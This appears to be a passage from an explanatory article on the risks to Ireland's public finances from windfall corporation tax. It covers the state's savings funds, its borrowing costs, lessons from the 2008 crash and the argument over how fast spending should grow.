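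In 2001 the state set up the National Pensions Reserve Fund and barred withdrawals until 2025. After the financial crisis began, the government changed the law and used €20.7 billion of the fund to rescue two banks. A government could also change the law to withdraw money early from the Future Ireland Fund, which would help in an emergency but leave future pensioners less secure.

The state might not need either fund at first, because a €6.3 billion slump in 2027 would still leave a projected surplus of about €2 billion. But the government is gradually spending the surplus, so the same slump in 2029 would leave a deficit of almost €5 billion, before any extra spending on unemployment.

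The state also had €25.1 billion in cash at the end of June 2026, according to the NTMA's *Investor Presentation July 2026* (2026). That would let it pay its bills for a while if investors stopped lending. But it borrowed some of the cash in advance, so not all of it counts as savings.

### Could the state borrow instead?

Ireland's public debt was €210 billion at the end of 2025, after falling for four years in a row. The NTMA (2026) expects it to rise again, to nearly €250 billion. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council still projects that gross debt will fall as a share of modified national income, from 61.7% in 2025 to 57.6% in 2026 and 56% in 2027. Its figures imply that national income will grow faster than the debt.

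The state pays a low average interest rate of about 1.5% on this debt because it borrowed heavily while rates were very low. The average loan has around ten years left to run. Interest and other debt costs came to €3 billion in 2025, and the NTMA expects them to double by 2030 as old bonds fall due and the debt grows.

New borrowing costs the state more than twice the average rate on its existing debt. It paid 3.145% on a ten-year bond in January, according to The Irish Times' *NTMA raises €5bn in syndicated sale of 10-year bond* (2026), and 3.642% on a 17-year bond in May, according to RTÉ's *NTMA sells €2 billion of green debt maturing in 2043*. Lenders still regard Ireland as safe. In September, France and Italy were paying more than 4% to borrow for ten years, while Ireland's rate was closer to those of the safest euro area governments, according to The Currency's *Budget 2027 is expanding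 by the hour*.

If the entire windfall vanished from 2027 to 2029 and the government borrowed to replace it, the extra borrowing would total €66 billion. At 3.6% interest, that would add €2.4 billion to annual interest costs. Debt would be roughly 71% of national income in 2029, rather than the 55% the council projects.

A state could sustain debt at that level only if investors believed it would eventually close the gap. If they saw no plan to raise taxes or cut spending, they would demand more interest. The savings may be most useful for giving a government time to make those decisions.

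### The lesson of 2008

Ireland has already lost a large source of revenue that looked dependable. Stamp duty on house sales and capital gains tax raised nearly €7 billion in 2006, during the property boom, but only about €1.5 billion in 2009. Total tax revenue fell from around €47 billion in 2007 to €33 billion in 2009.

The budget went from a surplus of almost 3% of GDP in 2006 to a deficit of about 14% by 2009. The state lost affordable access to the bond markets in 2010 and had to borrow from the EU and the IMF. Governments raised taxes and cut public pay. They also cut public investment sharply, which is one reason the Irish Fiscal Advisory Council now wants a rule to protect it.

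The comparison with the years before 2008 holds best for the budget. Then, as now, a surplus made it easy to increase spending and cut taxes, even though much of the revenue depended on one boom. When that earlier revenue disappeared, the permanent spending commitments remained.

The state's finances looked safer in 2007 than they do now. Its debt was less than 30% of modified national income, about half today's ratio. The pension reserve held €21 billion, or around 13% of national income, while the two funds will hold about 6.5% at the end of 2026. The reserve had much of its money in shares and lost about 30% of its value in 2008.

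But the state lost much more than stamp duty in the property crash. Builders lost their jobs and stopped paying income tax, shops sold less, and the state spent about €64 billion rescuing banks that had lent to developers. Most of the corporation tax now at risk comes from sales to customers abroad. If Microsoft moved its software rights to America, the state would lose billions, but the move could have little effect on Irish employment and would barely affect the banks. Apple, Microsoft and Eli Lilly also sell different things, so a single slump is less likely to hit all three, whereas the property crash hit nearly every developer.

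Today's revenue is more vulnerable in one way than stamp duty was in 2006, because a few boards of directors in America could remove close to a tenth of the state's tax revenue even without a crash. Thousands of people paid stamp duty, so no single buyer could have had that effect.

### The argument over spending

The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council wants net spending to grow by no more than 4.5–5% a year, which is its estimate of the economy's sustainable growth rate plus 2% inflation. Net spending rose by 9.3% in 2025, and the government's summer plans implied 6% for 2027, before any overruns.

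The Central Bank also wants government spending to grow more slowly and the tax base to be broader, so that the state relies less on a few companies. Its economists estimated that if government spending grew by 9% a year instead of 5%, prices would be 1.7% higher by 2030. With almost everyone who wants a job already employed, some of the extra money would only raise the cost of hiring builders.

The ESRI said the government was not managing the public finances prudently and should tackle the underlying deficit, according to The Irish Times' *ESRI criticises Government for not managing public finances ‘prudently’* (2026). Alan Barrett of the institute argued that the state should gradually stop relying on the windfall.

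The Irish Examiner's *Budget 2027* (2026) quoted Simon Harris, the finance minister, as saying the budget had to "strike a careful balance". The government argues that Ireland needs homes, power lines and water pipes now, and that shortages could drive away the companies that pay the tax. The Central Bank agrees with much of this. Makhlouf called the doubling of public investment since 2019 potentially transformative. The Irish Times' *State must increase spending by €265bn by 2050* (2025) reported his 2025 estimate that the state would need to spend about €265 billion more over 25 years on ageing, housing and cutting emissions.

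But only about €1.2 billion of the €7 billion spending increase the government planned for 2027 was for capital projects. The government also planned €1.5 billion of tax cuts, although €1.2 billion of that would go towards adjusting income tax for wage growth.

The council estimated that existing commitments and services would cost €8.1 billion more in 2027, because of a growing and ageing population, higher prices and wages, planned investment and earlier overruns. To follow the council's advice, a government would have to find savings, raise some taxes or let some services fall behind demand. Those choices are unpopular when the headline balance shows a surplus.

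The two sides also disagree about borrowing to save. The government intends to put about €6.5 billion a year into the funds, according to the NTMA. That comes to €26 billion from 2027 to 2030, more than the €21.4 billion in surpluses projected for those years. Harris called borrowing to invest in competitiveness and the needs of an ageing population a "very good use of borrowing", according to the Irish Examiner's *Harris defends potentially borrowing money for wealth funds*. The Irish Fiscal Advisory Council objects that the government is now spending the risky tax receipts that the funds were supposed to save.

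If the state borrows €1 billion at 3.1% and the fund earns 6% a year, after 15 years the investment grows to €2.4 billion and the debt, with interest, to €1.6 billion. If the fund earns only 2%, the investment grows to €1.35 billion and the state loses money. Harris may well be right over 15 years, but borrowed savings add little protection against a crash in 2027, because the state would owe as much as it had put aside.

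The European Commission found that Ireland exceeded its EU spending limit in 2025, but it won't act while public debt is below 60% of GDP and any deficit is below 3%. The Central Bank and the council both want a binding Irish rule. If the EU measured the deficit using the underlying balance as a share of modified national income, Ireland would already be over the 3% limit in 2026.
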